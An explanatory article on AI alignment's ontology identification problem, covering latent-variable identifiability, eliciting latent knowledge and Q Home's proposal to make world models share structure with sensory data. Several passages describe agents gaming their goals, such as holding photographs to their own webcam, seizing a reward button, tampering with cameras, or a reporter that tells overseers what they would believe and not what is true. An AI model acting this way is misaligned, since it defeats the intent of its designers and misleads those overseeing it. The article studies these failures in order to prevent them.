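# Constraining World Models to Share Structure with Sensory Data

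## Why is it hard to give an AI a goal about real things?

Constraining world models to share structure with sensory data is a proposal in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. An AI learns about its surroundings through a stream of input such as video, but its users usually care about the surroundings, not the video. In forum posts in 2025, the pseudonymous writer Q Home proposed restricting the AI's model of the world to things that behave like the simple patterns in its input, so that the physical cause of a picture can be recognised by its likeness to the picture. Nobody has implemented the idea. It addresses a problem that alignment researchers had by then been describing under several names for more than a decade.

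An AI might be connected to a webcam that points at a strawberry on a table. The AI is an *agent*, meaning that it takes in data from the world and produces outputs that affect the world, perhaps by moving a robot arm. Its *sensory data* are the raw input it receives, in this case a grid of pixel values that changes many times a second. Light bounces off the strawberry, the camera turns the light into numbers, and the agent receives only those numbers.

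To act sensibly, the agent needs a *world model*, the part of it that represents its environment and predicts future sensory data. If the arm bumps the table, a decent world model predicts how the red patch in the image will shift. Doing this well probably requires tracking quantities that aren't in the pixels, such as how far away the strawberry is or where the lamp stands. A quantity that the agent infers rather than observes directly is a *latent variable*. A model's *ontology* is the set of things, properties and relations it uses to describe the world. One model of the scene could have fruit and lamps in its ontology, another could have only atoms, and a third could divide the scene in a way people have no words for.

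### The photograph in front of the webcam

Suppose a teacher wants an AI agent to pursue a goal involving strawberries, and teaches it what a strawberry is by showing it objects labelled "strawberry" or "not strawberry". The teacher means the labels to describe the objects causing the agent's sensory data. But the agent receives labelled pixel patterns, so it could just as well learn that a strawberry is a certain arrangement of pixels. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky used this example to state an open problem in *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data* (2016).

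The second idea is a *sensory concept*, which applies to patterns in sensory data. The teacher had in mind a *causal concept*, which applies to the external thing that produces the data. As long as every red, seeded, heart-shaped patch in the lessons comes from a real strawberry, the two concepts agree on every example, so the labels give the agent no reason to prefer one over the other. But once the agent can act, it can create cases where they disagree. An agent with the sensory concept can fully meet its goal by printing a photograph of a strawberry and holding it up to its own webcam. Yudkowsky argues that almost nothing people want can be achieved just by making a camera register certain pixels, so a safe way of giving goals to a capable agent must somehow direct those goals at the causes of the data.

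Replacing the labels with rewards does not help. Arbital's *Environmental goals* describes an agent that should put an apricot on a plate, and a human observer who presses a reward button when they see one there. (Arbital was an online reference work, discontinued in 2017, that published a lot about AI alignment.) At first, the agent gets the reward by putting an apricot on the plate. But it can get the reward without an apricot if it can easily make fake apricots that fool the observer, take control of the button, or alter the signal the button sends.

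Arbital also gives the situation in symbols. Let E₁ to Eₙ be latent variables that describe the environment, with E₁ standing for "there is an apricot on the plate", and let R be the reward. During training, the designers clip the agent's actions to a narrow range, for instance by holding each number in its output between 0 and 0.5. Within that range, only the first few variables, E₁ to Eₘ, change. The rest stay at zero, and while they do, R equals E₁ exactly, so nothing in this phase would warn the designers of a problem. When they later lift the limit, the agent can move the remaining variables away from zero. Some of their values give it reward even when E₁ is 0, and it can get reward this way more often than by supplying apricots. The article predicts that an agent under ordinary training methods would learn to produce apricots in the first phase and switch to the easier route in the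 second, though nobody had run the experiment when the article appeared.

One natural fix is to include the tricks in the lessons. Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, considers this in *Stable Pointers to Value II* (2018), using the example of an agent whose goal is to build bridges. The trainer places a television in front of the camera, plays footage of a finished bridge, and labels the result "not a bridge". This works for the tricks the trainer thinks of, but the agent keeps learning after the lessons stop and can find others.

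Demski's second option is more promising. The agent first learns a world model purely by trying to predict well, and a separate classifier then learns the goal from the model's states rather than from the images. A plan to play a video now fails because the model state it leads to contains no bridge. But the classifier could instead learn that "building a bridge" means being one of the situations that humans labelled as bridge-building for this particular system. This hypothesis always fits the labels at least as well as the intended one. More examples cannot rule it out, because a counterexample would have to be a training case that humans labelled both positive and negative. Demski tentatively suggests having people judge the hypotheses directly, for example by classifying invented cases set in worlds without human labellers. To do that, people need to understand what is in the model.

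Yudkowsky proposed a "toy" version of the problem as a test, and called even this version pretty difficult. It asks for a program with five features:

- (a) it models its environment in terms of causes and effects;
- (b) it can form concepts at every level of that model, down to the sensory data themselves;
- (c) it can acquire a concept as its goal and act on it;
- (d) it is in principle able to fool its own sensors or make counterfeit objects; and
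- (e) its behaviour shows that it has learned the causal goal, because it pursues only the real thing even where a fake is within its reach.

Features (b) and (d) keep the test from being trivial. The system could not pick the wrong concept if it were unable to form concepts about pixels. If it had no way to fake a strawberry, it would find a real one whichever concept it had learned. Arbital's apricot problem similarly requires that the agent be able to interfere with every sensory channel. If one channel always tracked the apricot and could not be altered, an agent whose goal depended only on that channel would appear to succeed.

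### Looking for diamonds in a world model

The designers could instead write the goal directly in terms of the world model, without using labels. They would then have to find what represents the strawberry in the model. This is an example of the *ontology identification problem*, the problem of finding the things a goal refers to inside a model whose representation is unknown or may change.

Strawberries are hard to define precisely, so the standard illustration uses diamond instead. In *Diamond maximizer*, Yudkowsky (2015) asked for a program that would turn as much matter as possible into diamond, given vast computing power. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms, and a carbon atom is any nucleus with six protons. This goal avoids disputes about human values, so any remaining difficulty must have another source. Yudkowsky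 also assumed that the program runs on a computer outside the physics of its world and meets no other agents like itself. He thought it plausible that ontology identification would then be the main difficulty left. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, doubted in a comment that making diamonds was much easier than the problem people really care about.

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* distinguishes two things that a programmer might not know. The first is the substrate, meaning what diamond is ultimately made of. The definition of diamond mentions protons, which consist of quarks, and there may be something more fundamental than quarks that physicists have yet to discover. If so, a definition in today's terms does not describe diamond at the most basic level. The second is the representation, meaning how the agent's model encodes diamond as data, which even a programmer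 with a perfect theory of diamond would not know.

Arbital uses an idealised agent called AIXI-tl to show how bad the second difficulty can get. AIXI, which Marcus Hutter reviews in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), is a mathematical model of a superintelligent agent. It considers every computable hypothesis about how its actions lead to its sensory inputs and rewards, and acts to maximise its expected reward. AIXI-tl is the finite variant, whose hypotheses are all the programs shorter than *l* bits that run in less than time *t*.

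Each of these hypotheses is a program that takes in the agent's actions and predicts the next input. People can interpret the prediction because it has to match the format of the webcam's data, but they have no such guide to what happens earlier in the program. The program may contain a simulation of the room that is accurate to the atom, but nobody knows its format, and there is no general rule for getting a count of carbon atoms from an arbitrary program that predicts well. In Arbital's most extreme example, the best predictor simulates a large universe in which a superintelligent civilisation evolves and has some motive to predict the agent's webcam. To find out how much diamond there is in the real world, one would have to decode the simulated universe, locate the civilisation, decode its thoughts, and hope that somebody there had a concept like "diamond" and had already worked out the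 amount.

A designer can therefore give AIXI-tl goals only about its inputs. If the goal is to see pictures of diamonds, Arbital predicts that the agent will build a device that seizes the webcam and shows it pictures of diamonds, the same problem as in the strawberry photograph example.

Arbital's main suggestion is to restrict which programs count as explanations. If every hypothesis had to be a causal network, for instance, it would at least make sense to ask what caused a picture of a diamond, whereas an arbitrary program may have no part that corresponds to the cause. Q Home's shared-structure constraint, which admits or favours only variables that show the simple regularities of sensory data, is a restriction of this general kind. Such restrictions do not guarantee a solution, and Arbital describes problems that would face AIXI-atomic, an agent that can represent only worlds made of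 classical atoms.

### When the physics changes

Even if the designers can read the AI's model, a goal written in terms of that model can fail when the model changes. In an example from Arbital, the model's basic objects are atoms, the number 6 marks carbon, and each atom has a list of the atoms it bonds to. A goal about diamond is then easy to write as a count of the type-6 objects whose list contains exactly four type-6 objects. Later the agent studies some experiments, discovers nuclear physics, and replaces its model with one whose basic objects are protons, neutrons and electrons. The new model has no type-6 objects for the goal to count, even though the amount of diamond in the world hasn't changed.

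Peter de Blanc, in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), had already called this an ontological crisis, in which the agent replaces its ontology and its original goal may not be well-defined in the new one. A person would simply conclude that carbon atoms had been nuclei with six protons all along. Arbital calls the problem of getting an agent to redefine the terms of its goal in this common-sense way *utility rebinding*, after the utility function, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome according to how well it meets the goal. Arbital had no candidate formula for doing this.

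The redefinition can also involve a judgement. An agent that has learned about neutrons can tell carbon-12 from carbon-14, which forms the same bonds but is heavier, and the old goal doesn't specify whether both count. Arbital compares this to the way people argue over whether a chimpanzee is a person, once they know that minds have parts and that chimpanzees have some of them. The agent could ask its programmers, but it would also have to find "programmer" in the new model.

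This problem can arise without a revolution in physics. A practical agent would think about an aeroplane in terms of wing shapes when it worked on aerodynamics and in terms of atoms when it worked on chemistry. It might well find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it learned anything new about what diamonds are. Arbital expects trouble from such changes in representation first. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, a 2016 University of Tartu thesis, argues that "ontology identification" covers many problems of unequal difficulty, with changes in a model's level of detail as one broad class. That seems right, at least about difficulty, since renaming carbon is much easier than decoding the simulated civilisation.

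### People have latent variables too

In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), John Wentworth argues that a goal about real things is hard even to state correctly, because what people value is a function of latent variables in their own models of the world. People care about trees, cars and the happiness of strangers, none of which is raw data from the eyes. They also care about the true values of these variables, not their own estimates. Someone who wants a missing friend to be living happily does not just want to believe it. But some of the variables may not match anything real. A person can sincerely want ghosts to be happy, and it is unclear what an AI should do about that if ghosts don't exist. The pointers problem is to say which things in the environment, or in another agent's model, correspond to the latent variables in a given model, and what "correspond" means here. An AI that adopts the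 human's model inherits its mistakes and predicts badly, but in a better model the inputs to human values may be undefined. Wentworth does not think the problem is hopeless, because "tree" picks out a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and even an alien with a very different model could notice that examining one tree tells you about others.

### Is the problem an artefact of the example?

A commenter on Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* argued that the difficulty in the diamond story is an artefact of the toy example. In the commenter's view, making diamonds sounds so simple that people are tempted to write a model of the world by hand and point to the diamonds in it, which everyone agrees is a dead end for real goals. Serious proposals let the system learn what a word refers to from its perceptions. The mechanism that first taught it what a "programmer" is could teach it again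 under the new physics or, more likely, its beliefs about programmers would adjust along with its other beliefs. Six months later, the commenter still thought the concern serious and reported that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had raised it independently.

The objection is reasonable when applied to rebinding. If nobody writes "type 6" into the goal, the goal doesn't break when type 6 disappears. Demski's classifier already works roughly as the commenter describes, since it relearns its task from the original examples whenever the model changes. But if those examples failed to distinguish the strawberry from the pixels, or the bridge from the act of labelling it, they will fail again under the new physics. The commenter did not claim otherwise, and agreed that getting agents "to actually care about stuff in the real world" does seem to be a real problem.

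*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a case of that remaining problem without a hand-written ontology. Developers train a model to predict what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planning algorithm searches for actions whose predicted results look good to people. Some of those actions tamper with the cameras. The model may well contain the information that tampering would happen, since it has to predict the footage that follows. But the developers trained it only on the footage and do not know which of its internal variables, if any, stands for the tampering.

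## Why does accurate prediction not settle what a model's variables stand for?

Two models can make exactly the same predictions with variables that stand for different things. Training a model to predict camera footage accurately therefore doesn't guarantee that it will have one variable for the strawberry's position and another for the lamp. Designers who train for accuracy alone can't count on finding such variables afterwards.

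Statisticians study this question under the name *identifiability*. In *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023) treat a statistical model as a family of probability distributions over possible data, one for each setting θ of its parameters. The model is identifiable if different settings always give different distributions, so that P(θ₁) = P(θ₂) implies θ₁ = θ₂. A coin with an unknown bias is identifiable, because enough flips reveal the probability of heads. Their counterexample is a computer program that imitates a coin by drawing a hidden number from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and printing "heads" if the number is zero or more. The chance of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ, so it is about 84% whether the mean and standard deviation are both 1 or both 2. No number of flips can distinguish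 these settings, and neither can a better learning algorithm, because identifiability is a property of the model, not of the fitting method.

A world model's latent variables are identifiable if every model that fits the data and satisfies the constraints has the same latent variables, up to a stated ambiguity.

### Scrambling the strawberry and the lamp

Suppose a camera takes separate photographs of a strawberry, and only the strawberry's left-right position, s₁, and the lamp's brightness, s₂, vary between them. Both variables are measured in standard deviations from their averages, and they are independent and Gaussian. A *decoder* f, a function from latent variables to images, produces the photograph x = f(s₁, s₂), and different pairs (s₁, s₂) give different photographs.

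The pairs form a round cloud when plotted on a plane. Its density is proportional to exp(−(s₁² + s₂²)/2), which depends only on a point's distance from the origin. We can rotate each point around the origin by 90 degrees for each unit of that distance. The point (1, 0) then moves to (0, 1), (2, 0) moves to (−2, 0), and (4, 0) makes a full circle. Each point stays on its own circle, and the points on each circle were already spread evenly around it, so the cloud keeps the same distribution. The new coordinates, z₁ and z₂, are therefore also two independent Gaussian variables.

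A second model can use z₁ and z₂ as its latent variables, with a decoder that first undoes the turn and then applies f. It generates the same photographs with the same probabilities, and if half of a photograph is covered, both models fill in the rest the same way. But when the strawberry moves from 1 to 2 under a steady lamp, the second model's scrambled variables (z₁, z₂) go from (0, 1) to (−2, 0). Anyone who read z₁ as the strawberry's position and z₂ as the lamp's brightness would conclude that the strawberry had moved two units the other way and that the lamp had dimmed.

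Statisticians have known a milder version of this problem for decades. Factor analysis explains data as a linear mixture of hidden Gaussian factors. One can rotate the factors together and adjust the decoder to compensate, and the predictions stay the same. *Independent component analysis* (ICA) solves the linear problem by assuming that the hidden variables are independent and not Gaussian. A square cloud of points, for example, looks different after most rotations, so one can recover its original orientation from the data. Hyvärinen and colleagues trace the proof to Darmois and Skitovich in the 1950s.

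### Two impossibility results

Assuming that the variables are independent and non-Gaussian does not identify them if the decoder can be any smooth, invertible function. Darmois found the reason in 1952. If the observed quantities are people's height and weight, for example, one can replace each person's weight with the fraction of people of the same height who weigh less. At every height, this fraction is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so it is independent of height. Height and the fraction together still determine the weight. One could also start from almost any smooth mixture of height and weight and construct a variable independent of it in the same way. Assuming a non-Gaussian shape does not help, because one can stretch the resulting variables to have any distribution.

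Hyvärinen and Pajunen generalised this construction in 1999. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2018) point out in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* that it has an absurd consequence: if independence is the only test, any observed variable could count as one of the hidden components. For the agent with the webcam, the brightness of a single pixel could count as a hidden cause of the picture.

The 1999 paper gave a second construction, which *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (Buchholz, Besserve and Schölkopf, 2022) explains using *measure-preserving transformations*. These move individual points but leave the overall distribution unchanged, and the turn in the strawberry example is one of them. If f is the true decoder and m is such a transformation, then applying m and then f fits the data exactly as well as f alone. Whenever the hidden variables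 have a smooth density, some of these transformations mix the variables together.

Only some restrictions on the decoder help. Buchholz and colleagues proved that ICA stays unidentifiable even if the decoder must preserve volume. In the strawberry example, for instance, the turn preserves area, so combining it with an area-preserving decoder gives another permitted decoder with scrambled variables.

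Machine-learning researchers met the same problem in work on *disentanglement*, which means learning a representation in which each variable follows one real factor, such as an object's colour or position. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) considered any set of two or more independent latent variables with a probability density, including uniform and Gaussian variables. They proved that infinitely many one-to-one transformations keep the joint distribution the same while making every new variable depend on every old one almost everywhere. A method that learns only from images therefore cannot distinguish the disentangled model from the transformed ones.

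The theorem covers arbitrary models, but a real trained network might tend to learn tidy versions rather than scrambled ones. Locatello and colleagues tested this by training more than 12,000 models, using six methods, seven data sets, six settings of each method's main parameter and 50 random seeds. All the methods compressed each image into ten numbers, from which a second network rebuilt it, and added a penalty meant to encourage disentanglement. The team used the true factors to score how well each model had separated them.

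The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in scores on average. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed. Because of the seed, a run with a poor setting often beat one with a good setting. The researchers also found no reliable way to identify the good runs without knowing the true factors. When they took settings that had scored well on one data set and used them on another, with the same scoring measure, the result matched or beat a randomly chosen model in 59.3% of trials. When the measure also changed, this fell to 54.9%, barely better than guessing.

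The percentages are dated because they describe small networks trained on simple images, but the theorem applies to networks of any size. Locatello and colleagues concluded from it that learning the right variables may be possible in practice, but only if the learning method has built-in assumptions that match how the data arise.

### Which ambiguities are harmless?

Requiring the data to single out one exact model would be too strict. Kori and Russo (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models*, describe a robot that pushes a red block and a blue block around a table. Its model could store the red block in the first slot and the blue block in the second, or the reverse. These two models are mathematically different, but they support the same predictions and decisions once their slots are matched. Kori and Russo therefore ask for *identifiability up to equivalence*, which requires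 that any two models that produce the same observable data differ only in ways that preserve what matters for the task.

Buchholz and colleagues state the condition for decoders using a set S of tolerated changes to the latent variables. If two permitted decoders f and f′ produce the same distribution of data from their respective latent variables, then the map from the first model's variables to the second's, f′⁻¹∘f, must belong to S. For linear ICA, S contains only reorderings and rescalings of the variables. A person who knew the variables only up to these changes could still find the one that represents the strawberry's position by watching which variable changes when the strawberry moves.

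*Linear identifiability* is a weaker guarantee, under which S contains every invertible linear map. It excludes the turn in the strawberry example because that turn bends straight lines into spirals. But it allows one learned variable to be position plus brightness and the other to be position minus brightness, so a designer would still need to find the combination that gives position before writing a goal about it.

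Both kinds of guarantee hold only on the *support* of the data, the region where observations can occur. Buchholz and colleagues note that two decoders that agree there may differ outside it. In Arbital's apricot example, some features of the environment stay at zero throughout training, so even a perfect identifiability theorem for the training data would not establish what a model's variables do once the agent can change those features.

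### Many worlds behind one interface

So far the data have been separate photographs, but an agent also acts and observes what happens next. *AI in a vat* (Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri, 2025) analyses this richer case, with the aim of designing simulated environments for testing AI agents. The title refers to the philosophical thought experiment in which a computer feeds plausible signals to the nerves of a brain in a vat.

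Here, an *interface* is the set of probabilities of every sequence of outcomes the agent might receive, given every sequence of actions it might take. It covers only actions and outcomes, not strawberries or any other objects. A world model adds a hidden state at each moment. The current outcome must depend only on the current state and action, and future actions must not affect past states. Very different hidden states can satisfy both conditions and generate the same interface, in which case no agent, however intelligent, could tell them apart.

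Rosas and colleagues prove that every interface has at least one world model. Their proof uses a model whose hidden state is the complete record of past actions and outcomes. This model gives perfectly accurate probabilities, but it contains only sensory data and the agent's own actions, so it has no variable for a strawberry.

Smaller models can leave things out too. Suppose a sealed tube holds five red and five black balls in random order, and a robot can either take out the next ball or have the tube refilled and reshuffled. One world model tracks the order of the balls in the tube, with 252 possible colour orders. Another tracks only how many balls of each colour have come out since the last refill. Both models give the same predictions after every history. After three red balls and one black, for example, both give a probability of one third that the next ball is red. But only the first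 model has a variable for the colour of the ball at the bottom of the tube, which matters if a person wants that ball to be red.

In one sense, prediction does single out a unique model. Rosas and colleagues group all the histories after which the agent should expect the same future, and use these groups as hidden states. They call the result the *ε-transducer*. If we merge the states that give identical predictions in any world model whose state contains only information from the past, we get the ε-transducer. In the tube example, its states are the counts of red and black balls.

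This is of limited help to a designer, because the ε-transducer is unique only up to a relabelling of its states. The turn in the strawberry example is such a relabelling. A model of video can use the scrambled variables and still predict every frame as well as the original does, provided its rule for how they change undoes the turn, applies the original rule, and then turns the result again. Ruling out scrambling therefore requires some further assumption about how the variables behave over time, even with access to whole sequences.

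Choosing the most compact model does not reliably solve the problem either. Rosas and colleagues show that reaching the smallest possible number of states can require negative "probabilities". Nobody can simulate such states or interpret them as possible situations in the world, so the researchers describe a trade-off between efficiency and interpretability.

### The translator and the simulator

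People can resolve this ambiguity with labels when they can see the answer. If they recorded the strawberry's position in a few hundred photographs, it would be easy to tell z₁ from s₁. The report on eliciting latent knowledge by Christiano and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center concerns cases where people cannot see the answer.

In its main example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault. The developers have a model, called the *predictor*, that forecasts the camera footage. They add a *reporter*, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions in ordinary language, such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train the reporter on scenes simple enough for people to be confident of the answers, and hope that it will also answer correctly in scenes where a thief has made the footage misleading.

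Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The first is a *direct translator*, which converts the predictor's variables into the ones people use. If the predictor stores what is at each point in space, the translator finds the diamond's location and checks whether it is inside the vault. The second is a *human simulator*, which works out what a person watching the predicted video would believe and gives that as its answer. In the training scenes, people's beliefs are correct, so the two reporters give the same answers and get the same scores. But when the thief leaves a convincing picture of the diamond on the camera, the translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the simulator answers that it is safe. If people have mislabelled any training scenes, the simulator scores higher than the translator, because it reproduces their mistakes.

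Favouring the simpler reporter in training may not select the translator, because Christiano and colleagues argue that which reporter is simpler depends on the predictor. The simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason about the world, but that model stays the same size however large the predictor grows. The translator needs only a rule for each human concept, but the rules have to connect that concept to the predictor's variables, and there is no obvious limit to how complicated they can become. If the predictor works with rigid bodies, finding the people in a room may be fairly easy. It is harder if the predictor works with molecules, and harder again with atoms or fields. At some point simulating the human becomes simpler than translating, even for a narrow set of questions. Christiano and colleagues admit that the example isn't particularly realistic and that physics alone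 could not make translation more complicated forever, but they think other mismatches between human and machine concepts could have the same effect.

A penalty on computing time looks somewhat better to them. The translator can reuse work that the predictor has already done, while the simulator has to reason through the human model afresh. They could not rule out that some set of training questions is hard enough for this advantage to make translation faster than simulation. But if the human reasoning needed for the training questions takes little computation, translation is again slower once the predictor is large enough.

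Another idea was to reward reporters whose answers respond to changes in the predictor's state, since a simulator ignores most of that state. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes how a reporter can earn this reward without being more truthful. The reporter can use the state as a source of random numbers, pick one of the possible worlds consistent with the video, and answer as if that world were real. Its answers then vary greatly with the state but are no more accurate.

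These are worst-case arguments. Christiano and colleagues claim only that they had no good reason to expect ordinary training to produce the translator, not that it would produce a simulator. The scrambled strawberry raises a similar problem, but here the predictor stays fixed and the ambiguity lies in how to read it. The translator would have less to do if the predictor's variables already resembled human concepts, which is a reason to place conditions on the predictor itself.

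Selecting the variables therefore requires a criterion besides predictive accuracy, and video of the strawberry suggests one possibility, which is to favour variables that change slowly. Suppose the strawberry drifts slowly from 1 to 2 under a steady lamp. Only one of the original variables changes, and it changes by one unit. Both scrambled variables change, and together they move more than twice as far in the same time. A rule that favours slow change would choose the original variables here, but only because the strawberry moves slowly.

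## What would it mean for a world model to share structure with sensory data?

A rule that favours slow change is one way to make a world model share structure with sensory data. Simple patterns in sensory data tend to last, to move without jumping, and to move slowly. A latent variable shares structure with the data if it changes over time in the same simple ways. Q Home proposes building the world model from such variables, then looking for the physical cause of an image among the variables that behave like the image.

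Q Home proposed this in two posts on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI alignment, on 4 February and 30 April 2025. The posts are informal, with no theorem, program or experiment, and no one has implemented the idea yet. In a forum profile, Q Home reports doing conceptual research and having "no mathematical or programming skills".

### Ducks on a lake

Q Home starts with a guess about how people come to care about objects rather than images. On this guess, people first form very small models that each predict one basic aspect of what they see, then build a larger model out of them that predicts everything they see.

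Someone who watches ducks on a lake might notice three patterns. The ducks don't suddenly vanish (permanence), they don't skip from place to place (continuity), and they seem to move in a space with depth as well as height and width. Each pattern helps predict what the person will see a moment later. The same patterns are also useful in much deeper theories. The person can imagine atoms as tiny things that move continuously through three-dimensional space, rather like ducks. They can then easily match each cloud of atoms to a duck-shaped patch in their view, because the two move in similar ways.

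Q Home accepts that this works less well for quantum mechanics, but answers that the strange parts of quantum mechanics also feel less "real" to people and matter less when people define an object. By contrast, the programs that AIXI-tl considers need not contain any pieces that resemble a duck or its image.

### A room full of animals

The February post, *Half-baked idea*, turns this into a search procedure. In its example, a camera films a room full of animals, and the AI should care about the animals rather than their images. Q Home assumes that the AI models the world as objects interacting in space and time, but isn't sure how much trouble this assumption causes.

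The animals in the video move continuously, have certain sizes, and move at certain speeds relative to each other. Q Home calls these basic regularities "P properties". In the first version of the procedure, the AI searches for the best world model that contains objects with similar properties. Ideally, it finds clouds of atoms that move like the animals in the video.

But the AI might instead find a model that contains the camera's screen. The patches of colour on the screen have all the required properties, because the properties came from those patches. The AI would then care about the movement of pixels, just like the agent with the strawberry photograph.

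The world is full of objects with these properties that never appear on camera. A model of the screen leaves them out, so Q Home changes the rule to favour the model with the most such objects. The AI could exploit this new rule by filling any model with smoothly moving objects that do nothing, so Q Home adds a limit on the model's complexity and a ban on useless variables. Q Home also suggests measuring something like "density", the number of variables with P properties that contribute to a particular relevant situation, instead of the number in the whole model.

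The full procedure has three steps:

1. People give the AI a list of basic regularities.
2. The AI searches, under a complexity limit, for the world model with the greatest density of variables that show these regularities, and leaves out useless ones.
3. People state the goal in terms of this model, which they should be able to understand because its variables behave in familiar ways.

Q Home saw that the result might still be an alien ontology, and that the physical cause of a percept might not always behave like the percept. *Half-baked idea* answers both worries by saying that people normally care only about things they can interact with in daily life, which is a claim about human values rather than models.

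### A box made of tennis balls

*Half-baked idea* illustrates the proposal with an imaginary first-person video game. The landscape and everything in it are made of coloured balls the size of tennis balls, held together by a force. The character can push objects, and objects can break. A sun emits light particles that bounce off surfaces. Whenever the character moves, the game feeds the character's coordinates into a pseudorandom number generator, an algorithm whose output looks random, and uses the results to swap arbitrary balls. The player wants to push boxes to a certain spot.

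This world has several levels: the picture on the screen, structures of balls such as boxes, individual balls, waves of light, and individual light particles. Q Home thinks the AI should be able to work out that the goal concerns the structures. A player can control a box through ordinary play much more easily than a single ball, and light particles are too fast to interact with easily.

Q Home gives no numbers for the game, so these are invented for illustration. Suppose the character shoves a box and watches it slide at 2 metres per second across a scene 10 metres wide. The picture is 100 pixels wide and changes ten times a second. We can score each variable by its largest jump between consecutive frames, divided by the width of the scene. A low score means the variable changes slowly and without skipping.

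| Variable | Largest jump in one frame | Width of the scene | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the box's image | 2 pixels | 100 pixels | 0.02 |
| Position of the cluster of balls that forms the box | 0.2 m | 10 m | 0.02 |
| Position of a single ball that the game swaps at random | 6.3 m | 10 m | 0.63 |
| Position of a light particle | more than 10 m | 10 m | above 1 |

A cutoff of 0.05 keeps the image and the cluster and rejects the single ball and the light particle. Among the physical candidates, this is the result Q Home wants.

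The image and the cluster score the same because the character stands still and looks straight at the scene, so the picture is a scaled-down copy of the motion. If the character turned quickly, the image of a stationary box could sweep across 30 pixels in one frame and score 0.3. The physical box can therefore show the basic regularities better than its image does, which helps the proposal.

The cluster does worse on the test if the model defines it badly. A box 40 centimetres across holds about 200 balls. Suppose the model defines the box's position as the average position of the 200 balls it held at the start. When the game swaps one of them with a ball 6.3 metres away, the average moves by only about 3 centimetres, which adds 0.003 to the score. But as the swaps continue, the original balls scatter over the landscape and their average drifts away from the box. The model has to define the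 box as an arrangement that different balls can fill, and the jump score does not provide this definition.

Worse, many meaningless variables also pass. One example is the average position of any 25 balls from anywhere in the landscape. If the game makes one swap per frame, and a swap can move one ball at most 10 metres across the scene, the average moves by at most 0.4 metres, which gives a score of about 0.04. In a landscape of 1,000 balls, there are more than 10⁴⁹ ways to choose 25 of them. Nearly all of these averages are useless to a player, yet they change more slowly and smoothly than the balls do. The ban on useless variables therefore has to exclude a huge number of candidates, but Q Home does not define "useless".

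### Does the density rule choose the physical box?

The cutoff doesn't separate the cluster from the image, since both score 0.02, so only the density rule is left. Suppose the scene has twelve boxes and three are in view. A model of the screen alone has three smooth variables, one for each image. A model of the ball structures has the twelve boxes plus the three images, because the screen is part of the world, so on a simple count it scores higher, 15 to 3.

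Density can give a different answer. If density means the share of a model's variables that show the regularities, the screen model scores three out of three. If the fuller model also tracks each of the 1,000 balls, fewer than 2% of its variables are smooth, so this version of the rule would favor the screen model.

Q Home's suggested definition works better. When one visible box slides across the view, the screen model has one smooth variable that contributes, and the physical model has two, the box and its image. But a model with an extra, invisible box that copies the real box's motion and passes it on to the image would have three. The physical model again ranks first only if the ban on useless variables excludes such additions.

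Accurate prediction also helps. When the character turns around, a model with all twelve boxes can predict which ones will come into view, unlike a model of only the current picture. However, a screen model could also make this prediction if it kept a record of everything the character has seen. Rosas and colleagues proved that such a record, together with the character's past actions, is enough for perfect prediction. But the record soon becomes much longer than a list of twelve positions, so a suitable complexity limit would exclude it. The density rule can therefore select the physical boxes in this game, but only with a complexity limit and a definition of uselessness that Q Home has not supplied.

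Even then, the winning model contains both the box and its image, and the designer has to attach the goal to the right one. The April post, *A single principle related to many Alignment subproblems?*, illustrates the same difficulty with a video game. A player who wants infinite lives can search the numbers in the game's memory, discarding those that don't decrease after losing a life, then those that don't increase after gaining one, and so on until only a few remain. Q Home suggests that people could find the variables they care about similarly, by filtering out everything that doesn't change according to simple rules.

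But Q Home also mentions that the search often ends with at least two numbers, one that controls the actual number of lives and one that controls the display. More filtering of the same kind won't separate them as long as they change together. The player can separate them by overwriting each in turn, because changing the real count also changes the display, but changing the display doesn't affect the real count. Once similarity has narrowed down the candidates, the same test can distinguish the box from its image, since moving the cluster moves the image but editing the image leaves the cluster where it is.

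### A ladder of variables

The cutoff in the ball game sorts variables into two groups. *A single principle related to many Alignment subproblems?* (Q Home, 2025) replaced this sort of division with a graded scale, based on the idea that people, by default, care only about variables they could in principle easily comprehend or optimise. Optimising a variable here means pushing it towards a value one wants.

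To define ease of comprehension, Q Home imagines a green ball in someone's field of view. The ball is easier to follow if it moves continuously, doesn't abruptly change direction, moves slowly compared with other things in view, and doesn't have countless parts. People use sensory data to choose a set X of such properties. They check how well every other variable, including latent ones, fits these properties, and sort the variables into classes from the most comprehensible, V₁, to the least, Vₙ.

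How easy a variable is to optimise depends on the actions people can take. In February, Q Home listed ordinary activities such as walking, moving things and staying in one place, all at human speeds. People can use these to change the distance between their body and their bed, but probably not the distance between two particular oxygen molecules. The April version also orders actions from the most comprehensible, A₁, to the least, Aₙ. It defines a variable as easy to optimise if changes in a simple action correlate with changes in the variable, though Q Home calls this definition incomplete.

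Applied to diamonds, the principle gives the following order, starting with what people are most likely to care about:

- images of diamonds, and the clouds of atoms that people call diamonds;
- individual atoms inside diamonds, which are very small;
- individual photons bouncing off diamonds, which are very fast;
- quantum entanglements between the atoms of diamonds and the atoms of other objects.

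The scale ranks the diamond and its image equally at the top, the same tie as in the ball game. It does better at excluding strange candidates. In the video game Super Mario Bros., for example, Mario's position ranks high because it changes slowly and responds to simple button presses. The current value of a pseudorandom number generator ranks low because it changes fast and discontinuously. Q Home adds that a player could naturally care whether the generator exists, because its existence is much easier to understand than its current value.

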